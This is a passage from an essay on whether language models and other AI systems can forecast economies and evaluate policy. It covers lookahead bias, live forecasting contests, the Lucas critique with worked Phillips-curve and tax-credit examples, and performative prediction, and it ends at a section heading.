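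Yan and colleagues also tested whether the difference between the two models' ratings of each headline predicted returns. A one-standard-deviation difference went with a return 26.4 basis points higher, which they call the "lookahead premium", so when the models disagreed, the one with hindsight tended to be right. The 2024 model also scores slightly higher on general language tests, so some of the premium might come from its being a slightly better model. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, since all twelve models had the same amount of training. A similar series of larger models, PIT-4B, had a premium of 40.1 basis points, while another series, ChronoGPT, had no statistically significant premium.

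These models are tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters each. Training each one took about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and training a leading model for every year would be enormously expensive. Reacting to a company headline overnight is also much easier than forecasting inflation a year ahead. Since the earliest model's training data stops in 2013, the series can't show how a language model would have done in 2008.

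### Forecasts made before the outcome

The other way to rule out memory is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, did this for six months with 16 US indicators, including inflation, payrolls and GDP. Four language models with web search made a new nowcast every hour until the official release. GPT-5 did best, tying with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

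The scoring gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices more in the past. A score of zero means matching the Bloomberg survey, so a model that copied the survey would also score zero. Three checks by Zhao and colleagues found no evidence of copying. They also let the models continue estimating for five days after each release, and the estimates jumped to the published figure. A test with web search therefore can't measure forecasting ability unless it stops before the release.

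Matching the Bloomberg survey is impressive for a general-purpose model, and GPT-5 was a year old when the study appeared. But six months include only about six releases of each monthly indicator, and the model was nowcasting rather than forecasting later periods.

#### Job postings

Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*. They gave three older language models an index of job postings on the website Indeed, covering 55 occupational sectors from 2020 to 2023, and asked them to forecast 2024 and 2025. They also used World Economic Forum estimates of AI-related jobs in ten industries. They compared the models' forecasts with a moving average of the last three values. The table shows typical errors in each dataset's own units, calculated as the square root of the average squared errors they report.

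| Forecast | Moving average | Best of nine language-model settings |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings by quarter, 2024–2025 | 22.9 | 34.7 |
| Job postings by year, 2024–2025 | 39.0 | 25.6 |
| AI-related jobs, 2023–2024 | 50.7 | 40.6 |
| AI-related jobs, 2020–2024 | 39.2 | 27.8 |

The moving average beat every language-model setting on the quarterly postings, which fall entirely after the models' training data. The models did better on yearly postings, but choosing the best of nine settings afterwards overstates their accuracy, and two years of data from sectors that rise and fall together provide few independent tests. In the last row, the models forecast five years from only four years of data, yet their errors were smaller than in the two-year forecast above it. Osborn and colleagues attribute this to leakage, since those years overlap with the training text.

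However, this benchmark hardly tests the argument for reading, because the prompts contained numbers, instructions and a role to play, such as "HR Manager", but no current news. One prompt asked the models to list important events first, but they had to do so from memory.

#### Contests with people and markets

The largest live contests mix economics with other subjects. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, including US economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters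 on market questions. The institute thinks AI may have an advantage on the data questions, where it helps to look up many figures and calculate how often something has happened before.

The superforecasters had made their predictions only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

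Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems forecast at all or just repeat the market prices shown in the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The index in the table gives 50 points to someone who always answers 50%.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
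| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have done significantly better if tested alone. Because others had already singled them out, their results deserve more weight than those of two entries picked from the 527 for their high scores. But for most entries, a respectable score on these questions mainly shows that the market was well informed.

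The same problem arose in a test on interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters had predicted Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, and the AI did as well as the market. According to its explanations, the AI had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier *Financial Times* analysis in which superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024–2025. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight decisions a year, so both comparisons rest on few cases.

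An AI forecaster can be useful without beating the market, provided it makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions. Averaging its forecasts with the prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, which would not happen if the system just copied the prices.

The forecasting site Metaculus has the longest run of fresh comparisons between AI systems and people. A score of zero means that the AI team and the professional forecasters did equally well. Wilson reports that the AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The AI team improved rapidly, but four professionals still ranked above every individual AI system in the summer. The questions run for months at most, and many concern companies or politics, such as how many cars Tesla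 will deliver in a quarter.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, saying that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges.

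### When memory is useful

A language model can legitimately use what it has read about past crises to forecast the future, just as an economist should use what they know about 2008. A model that has read thousands of accounts of bank runs may detect the early signs of another one, and removing that memory could make its forecasts worse. Memory becomes a problem only when researchers test the model on a crisis it has already read about.

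Suppose one model has learned that falling house prices and heavily indebted banks often lead to a deep recession, while another has learned only that US output fell in 2008. In a backtest starting in 2007, both would predict the recession and score equally well, but only the first would help predict the next crisis. Studies that use language models to imitate survey respondents from past years raise the same doubt, because the models may be remembering the survey results.

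Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that forecasts with a fake date might eventually serve as a cleaner backtest, once some model follows the cutoff instruction. Backtests with real dates probably overstate a model's skill, but a fake date would remove current news along with hindsight, so it may well lead to an understatement. In the three models tested, forecasts with real and fake dates differed most during crises.

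Live contests avoid both errors, but none of those described here has covered a US recession. Researchers could use a date-limited model to study one crisis by taking a model whose training text ends in 2019, giving it the news of February 2020 and asking it to forecast inflation. This would test the argument for reading on an example its supporters often use. But a model with 1.3 billion parameters might fail because it is small, and a success would show only that it could forecast inflation in one crisis.

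## Can a model trained on the past predict the effect of a new policy?

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that policymakers will behave much as before. A minister considering a new policy needs a policy counterfactual, which is a prediction of what would happen under that policy. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that models fitted to past data can't provide one, however well they forecast. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

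It has two premises and a conclusion:

- The relations in an economic model sum up the decisions of households and firms, which do what they think is best for them.
- What is best for them depends on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.
- So when policy changes, their decisions change, and the relations in the model change too.

Thomas Sargent, who developed these ideas alongside Lucas, illustrated them with football. If the offside rule changes, players will play differently, so records of earlier matches become a poor guide to later ones.

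Lucas credited Frank Knight, Jan Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak, among others, with noticing the problem before he did. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, a history of the dispute by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, adds Trygve Haavelmo, who discussed it in 1944. The early econometricians treated it as a practical difficulty that mattered in some cases, but Lucas said it invalidated the policy comparisons that economists were then making with their large models.

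### Unemployment at 3%, for a year

Suppose a country's inflation has fluctuated around 2% for thirty years and everyone has come to expect 2%. The records fit this Phillips curve exactly:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

A government might conclude from this that it can reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise. At 6% inflation, the equation gives 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3% unemployment.

But suppose unemployment really depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

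unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Unexpected inflation makes firms hire more, because their prices rise before wages do. Once workers expect 6% inflation, they ask for higher wages and the extra hiring stops. The table assumes that people's expectations move halfway to actual inflation each year, and that the government brings inflation back to 2% in year five.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment, old equation | Actual unemployment |
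|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.75 | 5 | 6.9 |

The old equation predicts correctly for a year, so anyone who evaluated the policy then would have called it a success. After that, unemployment moves back toward 5% while inflation stays at 6%, and bringing inflation down again raises unemployment to nearly 7%. If people had believed the government's plan from the start, they would have expected 6% inflation immediately, and unemployment would never have fallen.

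Economists could not have told the two equations apart using the thirty years of data, because expected inflation was 2% throughout. A neural network trained on those years could not have done so either. More data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5, which appears in both equations. Lucas assumed that the model was exactly right before the policy changed, so his argument applies to a perfectly trained network as much as to a regression from the 1970s.

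Even the 0.5 may depend on policy. In Lucas's version, each seller sees the price of their own product rise and has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation, which is no reason to produce more, and how much is extra demand for that product. Let σ² be the variance of surprises in the general price level and τ² the variance of price changes specific to one product. The seller's best guess attributes a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise price change to demand for the product, and output responds in proportion to that share. When the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic policy makes σ² nine times τ², the share falls to one tenth, and the same unexpected inflation raises output only a fifth as much.

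Lucas accepted that the large econometric models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept re-estimating the models and adjusting them for recent errors, which let the forecasts keep up with gradual changes in people's behaviour. If a model's coefficients drift at random, it can forecast the next quarter accurately, but its uncertainty grows without limit as the forecast horizon lengthens. Accurate short-run forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model can compare policies.

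The essay leaves one way to predict a policy's effects. The usual models treated θ, the numbers that describe how people behave, as fixed. Lucas proposed treating them as θ(λ), a function of the policy rule λ, and saw some hope of estimating this function from past data when governments announce changes of rule and people understand them. Lucas thought no model would ever predict the effects of unannounced, one-off decisions, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to tell them what the policy is.

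### How large the error can be

Lucas's most concrete example is the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by treating the credit as permanent. The arithmetic below applies Lucas's figures for interest (14% a year) and wear (15% a year) to a machine that costs $100.

The cost of using the machine for a year is its price plus interest, minus what it is worth at the end. Without a credit, this is $114 − $85 = $29. A permanent credit of $7 lowers the price to $93, but it also lowers the value of used machines, because new ones will still cost $93 next year. The yearly cost becomes 29% of $93, or $26.97, so the credit saves the firm about $2 a year.

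Now suppose that the credit is temporary, typically absent for five years and then available for one. A firm that buys in the year of the credit pays $93, and next year, when new machines cost $100 again, its used machine is worth $85. The yearly cost is 93 × 1.14 − 85 = $21.02. In a year without the credit, there is a one-in-five chance that machines will be $7 cheaper next year, which makes buying now less attractive, and the yearly cost is $30.19. The temporary credit therefore lowers the cost by $9.17, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one does.

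Lucas expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since firms can't adjust all their investment within a year. Still, the tax records would show a $7 credit in both cases. An AI system trained on permanent credits would badly underestimate the response to a temporary one unless its training data also included how long firms expected the credit to last, and those expectations varied.

### Did the critique explain the 1970s?

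The critique became famous because of stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment that followed the oil shock of 1973. The Phillips curve seemed to have disappeared, and Lucas had an explanation. In a 1982 letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, quoted by Goutsmedt and colleagues, Lucas distinguished the question of whether changes in behaviour are a serious problem for evaluating policy from the question of whether they caused the large models' forecast errors in the 1970s.

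The evidence on forecast errors mostly favours Lucas's opponents. Lawrence Klein found that a leading model of the US economy produced rising inflation and unemployment together once its builders added a shock to food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein simulated seven kinds of shock in another large model, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and only the energy crisis reproduced both problems. These economists were repairing their own models after the event, which makes a good fit easier. But their explanation is consistent with Hendry's view that forecasts usually fail because of unforeseen location shifts, not because of the problem Lucas described.

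Younger Keynesians tested whether behaviour had changed. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, publicly adopted a much tougher approach to inflation. Olivier Blanchard re-estimated the Phillips curve from a large commercial model, adding one year of data at a time, and found its coefficients roughly unchanged until at least 1982. But the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. That difference is plausible, since bond traders make their living by anticipating the Federal Reserve, while many wages stay fixed for a year or more.

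Robert Gordon and Stephen King found a 1967 break in how the money supply grew, but none in their equation for inflation. Several later studies found that bringing down inflation in the early 1980s reduced output about as much as estimates from the late 1970s had implied. The loss should have been smaller if people had quickly changed their expectations.

These tests had only a few years of data from after the policy change, and moderate shifts can take years to detect. Bennett McCallum raised a different objection, that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve would stick to its new policy, in which case the critique would not predict an immediate change in behaviour. This objection is fair, but it makes the critique less useful to policymakers, who can't know in advance whether people will believe an announcement.

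Relations that look stable can also change much later. Lucas presented evidence that inflation and interest rates both rise one-for-one with growth in the money supply. QuantEcon's *Two Illustrations of the Quantity Theory of Money* reports that Thomas Sargent and Paolo Surico extended the data and found that neither relation was stable across subperiods. Lucas had warned that such relations might fail to hold under conditions given by theory.

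Alan Blinder, who also found the Phillips curve stable, concluded that the critique is correct but that how much it matters varies from case to case, so economists have to check. This seems sensible, and Hendry's position is compatible with it because it mainly concerns forecasting. After a shift, a forecaster can update the model and recover within a few quarters. In the example above, such a forecaster would soon have noticed unemployment returning to 5%, but the government needed to know this would happen before it raised inflation.

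### A transformer in an artificial economy

Many economists responded to the critique by building structural models, whose basic parts, such as people's preferences and firms' technology, are meant to be policy-invariant, meaning that they stay the same when the policy rule changes. Central banks' DSGE models are structural models. In the Phillips curve example, a structural model would include expected inflation and a theory of how people form it. The prediction is then only as good as that theory, and past data often provide little evidence about which theory is right.

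In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas asked whether a neural network could learn this structure from data instead. They simulated economies using a New Keynesian model, a small structural model of output, inflation and the interest rate in which people's decisions depend on what they expect to happen. They then trained a transformer on the simulated data and tested it on parameter values excluded from training.

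For each test economy, the network received the parameters and random shocks and predicted output, inflation and the interest rate over 50 periods. Its predictions closely matched the true paths, including the turning points, and slightly underestimated only the size of the most extreme peaks and falls.

Gupta and Imas then gave the test economies a single shock and compared the predicted response with the true one. The shock was either a change in the interest rate needed to keep the economy in balance, a direct push to prices, or a surprise move by the central bank. The network usually got the initial direction and the rough size of the effect right. But its predicted responses swung back and forth too much, overshooting and sometimes changing sign. A central bank that relied on them might expect a rate rise to lower inflation, then raise it, then lower it again.

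For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted a linear reduced-form model, which predicted each variable from past values alone. Its mean squared error was about ten times the network's, and it greatly overestimated the initial effect of shocks. They concluded that transformers make the Lucas critique less of a problem in practice, at least for modest policy changes, but don't eliminate it.

Critics objected that the network was given too much information. The economics blog whymacro points out that the output of a standard DSGE model is fully determined by its parameters and the history of its shocks, and the network had both. For example, in the simple process y(t) = 0.5 × y(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) is the shock, someone who knows the 0.5 and yesterday's value can calculate today's value exactly if they also know today's shock. Without the shock, they will miss by e(t), however well they understand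 the process. The linear model was not given the shocks, so its larger errors do not show that it had learned less about the economy.

Gupta and Imas also drew the test economies from the same range of parameters as the training ones, so the network only had to fill in gaps between cases it had seen. Apoorva Lal reran the exercise with parameters from further outside that range, and both the forecasts and the shock responses got worse.

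Gupta and Imas accepted that the network's access to the parameters and shocks was a potential problem, but noted that it still had to learn how to turn them into a forecast. They ran a second experiment in which they gave the network only the variables an economist would see. The network's errors were substantially smaller than those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data as each new figure arrives.

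This comparison is fairer, but the whymacro post objects that the filter had to learn from a single history. No central bank has many histories of its own economy to train on. The simulated relations also drifted randomly, as in a VAR with changing coefficients, which is a different problem from people changing their behaviour in response to a government announcement.

The post also makes a broader complaint that neither experiment deals with what happens after policy rules change, and refers readers to a reply by the economist Gauti Eggertsson on this point. It makes the same complaint about the network that Chib and colleagues trained mostly on simulated histories, in which the central bank never changed its rule. In the first version of their results, that network correctly predicted that interest rates would stay near zero, but not when the Federal Reserve would raise them or how fast.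 It also predicted extreme deflation with high confidence just as inflation surged.

Ethayarajh, in *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, interprets Gupta and Imas's result as showing that a transformer can recover a New Keynesian economy given enough samples from it. But nobody can draw more samples of real regime changes. In Lucas's notation, the network learned an approximation to θ(λ) because the simulator provided many values of λ, while real economies provide very few.

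A tougher test would be to train the network only on economies whose central banks respond weakly to inflation, then tell it that the bank is about to respond strongly and have it predict the path of inflation before any new data arrive. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that a network can overcome the critique in that type of economy, though it would still have learned from unlimited simulated data.

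### Using the surprises in past policy

Central banks sometimes set interest rates higher or lower than their usual behaviour would imply. Economists call these deviations policy shocks and can use them somewhat like small experiments. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, economists can predict what a different policy rule would do from the measured effects of such shocks, without knowing the rest of the economy's structure.

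An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points this year and 1 point next year, and the central bank's rule is to raise interest rates by as much as inflation has risen. The bank wants to know what would have happened under a rule twice as strong. Past policy shocks have shown that:

- An unexpected one-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.5 points in the same year and has no effect the year after.
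- An announcement that rates will be one point higher next year lowers next year's inflation by 0.5 points. It also lowers this year's by 0.4 points, because firms look ahead when they set prices.

Let a be an extra rate rise this year, and b an extra rise next year that the bank announces now. The stronger rule holds in both years if

2 + a = 2 × (2 − 0.5a − 0.4b)

1 + b = 2 × (1 − 0.5b)

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, so under the stronger rule rates would have risen by 2.8 points and then 1.5, and inflation by 1.4 points and then 0.75.

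An older method, from Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, would use a new surprise each year. The table compares the results in points above normal.

| | Rates, this year | Inflation, this year | Rates, next year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger rule, which people understand | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| A surprise each year | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

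If each year's rate change comes as a surprise, people don't know this year that rates will be higher next year, so the estimate of this year's inflation is 0.1 points too high. That difference is the effect of expectations, which a model must include to meet the Lucas critique. McKay and Wolf's method includes it by making all the announcements at the start.

The method depends on two conditions. First, effects must be proportional, so that a rate rise twice as large has twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. Second, people must care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not about why the central bank chose it. Many standard models satisfy both conditions. The second fails in models where people try to infer what the central bank knows from what it does, as in some of Lucas's early work.

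McKay and Wolf also say the method is less suited to policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. A central bank can use it to help decide how strongly to react to an oil shock, but the government in the earlier example can't safely use it to predict what happens if inflation moves permanently from 2% to 6%.

The method is also hard to apply because it needs many different shocks. To reproduce any possible path of interest rates over four years, quarter by quarter, an economist would need 16 distinct kinds of policy shock. McKay and Wolf had only two. They looked for the combination that came closest to each of five alternative policies after a shock to investment, and got quite close for all but one, which was holding interest rates fixed.

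#### When history runs out

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that most of the monetary policy surprises economists have measured were short-lived changes in interest rates. History therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about what happens when a central bank raises rates for a few quarters, but little about what happens when it promises high rates four years from now. To address this, the researchers use measured effects where they exist and structural models only to fill in the rest.

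They tried four models. Two had a single typical household, and two had many different households, some of them short of cash. In each pair, one model assumed that firms and unions look far ahead when setting prices and wages, and the other assumed that they give the future little weight. In the short-sighted models, an event one year ahead gets about 18% of its full weight, and an event four years ahead gets about 0.1%. All four models matched the evidence on short-lived interest rate changes about equally well.

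Caravello and colleagues first asked how much steadier the US economy would have been from 1960 to 2019 if the Federal Reserve had always given equal weight to stabilising inflation, output and interest rates. The table gives the volatility of each series.

| | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Alternative policy, measured effects only | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
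| Alternative policy, measured effects plus a model (range of four) | 1.63–1.68 | 1.54–1.80 | 3.50–3.75 |

The measured effects alone give most of the reduction in output volatility, and the choice of model changes the answer only a little. The same was true for the question of how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen far below zero.

The answer to their question about 2021 depended on the model. Inflation had started to accelerate and looked likely to last, so the best policy depended on the effects of interest rates years ahead. In the models with far-sighted firms, the central bank could reduce inflation with little loss of output by promising tighter policy later, and it could even keep rates lower at first. In the models with short-sighted firms, that promise hardly reduced inflation, so the bank had to raise rates sooner and accept lower output. The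 measured effects alone did little to answer the question. The results were almost the same whether the models' households were alike or different.

Two models that fit the historical evidence equally well led to opposite recommendations for interest rates in 2021. Caravello and colleagues chose how short-sighted the firms in the models were, because they could hardly estimate it from the data. A neural network trained on the same history would also have needed some assumption about this, and its users might never have learned of it.

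This method needs a forecast under current policy and estimates of the effects of changing that policy. In a simulated economy, Caravello and colleagues found that forecasts based only on output, inflation and the interest rate had error variances at most about 10% larger than those of forecasts based on full information. The resulting counterfactuals nearly matched the true ones. If real economies are similar, the forecast is already the stronger of the two inputs, and better AI forecasting would do little to improve the policy advice.

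### How many experiments has history run?

Any successful AI adviser would have to learn a causal model of its environment, according to a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an agent that makes decisions after many different changes to its environment, and it measures those decisions by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. If the agent's regret stays small across a large enough set of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model. If its decisions are optimal, the model is exact. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough for making good decisions after such changes, and the theorem shows that a causal model is also necessary.

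The Phillips curve example illustrates why. Suppose a government asks an adviser which inflation rate will produce 4.5% unemployment. The right answer is one percentage point above the inflation rate people expect, so it is 3% if they expect 2% and 5% if they expect 4%. An adviser who relies on the old equation will always say 3%, which is right only when people expect 2%. An adviser who is right whatever people expect must be using the gap between actual and expected inflation in some form, whether or not anyone programmed it in. Someone who saw enough of this adviser's answers could work out the true equation, and Richens and Everitt show more generally that researchers can extract causal models from adaptive agents in this way.

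The theorem also implies that an adviser's good record under one policy shows little about how it would do under another. Both advisers give the same answers while expected inflation stays at 2%. But the theorem establishes only what a successful agent must have learned, not that any particular training method will produce such an agent or that the available data contain enough variation to learn from.

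The historical record probably doesn't contain enough clear examples for a model to learn the effects of large economic policies. The United States has changed its approach to monetary policy only a handful of times since the Second World War, and never at random. The Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy in 1979 because inflation was high, just as oil prices were jumping again, so it is hard to separate the policy's effect from that of everything else. Dozens of countries have adopted inflation targets since 1990, which adds cases, but many did so while inflation was falling around the world, and the countries differ in ways that may matter.

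For some policies, randomized trials provide better evidence. A government can give a wage subsidy to a random group of people and compare them with everyone else, and an AI system could learn a good deal from thousands of such trials. But a trial on a thousand people barely changes prices, wages and expectations elsewhere. A national subsidy would change all three, which are the changes the Lucas critique is about.

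Ethayarajh hopes that language models can overcome the shortage by learning from what people have written about past policy changes. Given a description of a proposed policy, such a model could reason about how firms and workers would respond. With enough text, few realistic policies would be entirely unlike anything in its training data.

A language model might well predict the effect of a new policy in simpler cases. Textbooks explain that workers ask for higher wages when they expect higher inflation, so a model would surely warn a government against accepting 6% inflation in order to get 3% unemployment. It would be much less help with the question about 2021. Economists have written at length about both far-sighted and short-sighted firms, but they still disagree because past policy has not provided the evidence to settle the matter, and a model cannot get that evidence by reading their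 arguments. A central bank could get closer to an answer by making a credible promise about interest rates several years ahead and measuring how firms change their prices, but this would be only one experiment.

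## What happens when people respond to the forecasts?

People change their behaviour in response to forecasts as well as to policies. If a trusted forecaster announces that house prices will fall, some buyers will wait, and prices may fall for that reason. If a traffic app shows a clear road, drivers will fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people do and so invalidate itself (see *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

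Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, and the extra wheat lowers the price, so that

price = 9 − 0.5 × published forecast

A forecast of $7 a bushel turns out wrong because it leads to a price of $5.50, but a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $6.

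A forecast can still come true when people respond to it. Let the forecast f and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the outcome when someone publishes f. At f = 0, the difference R(f) − f can't be negative, and at f = 1 it can't be positive. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for at least one f in this range, and that forecast comes true when published. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

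If the outcome doesn't change continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that stays accurate after people respond to it. Suppose a government always prevents a banking crisis when the published chance of one is 50% or more, but does nothing when the chance is lower, and the crisis then happens. Any published forecast of 50% or more is too high, and any lower forecast is too low.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know how people will respond to the forecast (R), including how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

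Palacio-Vera also shows that a forecast's effect depends heavily on whether people copy one another. Drivers try to avoid the roads that others will choose, but depositors who expect others to withdraw their money rush to do the same. When nearly everyone copies, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if the forecaster had no correct private forecast. A trusted forecast of a bank run could therefore cause a run on a sound bank.

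Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learning algorithm can always find public forecasts that are right on average, even when R is not continuous, though the forecaster may have to choose between forecasts at random. In the banking example, the forecaster could publish 49% or 51% with equal probability. The average forecast would be 50%, and a crisis would follow half the time.

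Those forecasts would be useless to a depositor, though anyone who knew the government's rule could predict every crisis from the published number. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass demanding checks of this kind yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. The government would do better if the forecaster always published 51%, because that would prevent every crisis, even though the forecast would be wrong every time.

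### Retraining on data the model has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people have responded to the model, and ℓ for the penalty for errors. The model's performative risk is

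PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and training changes only the predictions. Here θ appears twice, because changing the model also changes the data.

Engineers who notice that their data have drifted usually retrain the model. Suppose the outcome is 2 + b × forecast, plus random noise, and each retraining sets the new forecast to the average outcome under the previous one. The table leaves out the noise and starts both cases from a forecast of 0.

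| Round | Forecast, b = 0.5 | Outcome | Forecast, b = −1.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 | −3.25 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.875 | −3.25 | 6.875 |

With b = 0.5, the forecast approaches 4, which is correct because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. With b = −1.5, the correct forecast is 0.8, but each retraining overshoots it by more than the last. Each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the correct value by b, so the forecast settles only if b is between −1 and 1.

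Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the penalty rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how fast the slope of the penalty can change. With squared errors in the linear example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of b, so the condition again requires b to be between −1 and 1. If the response is stronger than that, or the penalty lacks either of these properties, retraining may never settle. In the banking example, the model would predict a crisis and none would occur, then after retraining it would predict no crisis and one would occur, and this cycle would repeat forever.

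When b = −1.5, a forecaster has better options than full retraining. One is to move only halfway towards the latest outcome each time, which gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0.75 and 0.81. Another is to estimate how people respond to the forecast. In the first two rounds of full retraining, raising the forecast by 2 lowered the outcome by 3, so b is −1.5 and the correct forecast is 0.8. With noisy quarterly data, the forecaster would need many more rounds to estimate b, and people's responses might change in the meantime.

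### A more accurate forecast that exaggerates

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. They call a model optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. In the linear example, a forecast of 4 is both stable and optimal. The stable and optimal forecasts differ when the forecast also changes how predictable the outcomes are.

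Suppose half of a country's firms are strong and half are weak, and an agency publishes each firm's chance of growing. A high figure attracts investors. A strong firm's true chance of growing is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which its published figure exceeds 50%. A weak firm's is 30%, minus a fifth of the amount by which its published figure falls below 50%. The results below follow from formulas that Perdomo and colleagues derive for a biased coin.

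| | Strong firms: published | Strong firms: true | Weak firms: published | Weak firms: true | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable forecast | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal forecast | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but it has a smaller error because it pushes the firms further apart and makes their outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An agency that earned bonuses for accuracy alone would have a reason to exaggerate, which would hurt the weak firms.

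An agency using the stable forecast would never learn about the alternative from its own records, because 75% of the strong firms would grow, as it had predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that a stable model can be far from optimal. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

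### Goodhart's law

People can also respond by changing the information that a model uses. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is closely related to the Lucas critique but applies to anyone with a reason to influence a measure, such as a school that teaches to the test.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with real credit data. A bank predicts who will default from features such as income and the number of open credit lines. Applicants learn what the bank looks for and adjust the features they can change, making larger changes to those that count more in the score, but their chance of repaying stays the same. The bank's old model then rates the applicants as safer than before, although just as many will default. In the simulation, everyone adjusts a given feature by the same amount,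 but in reality some applicants can do so more easily than others, which would also make the score worse at distinguishing those who will repay from those who won't.

### A network that predicts who will sell

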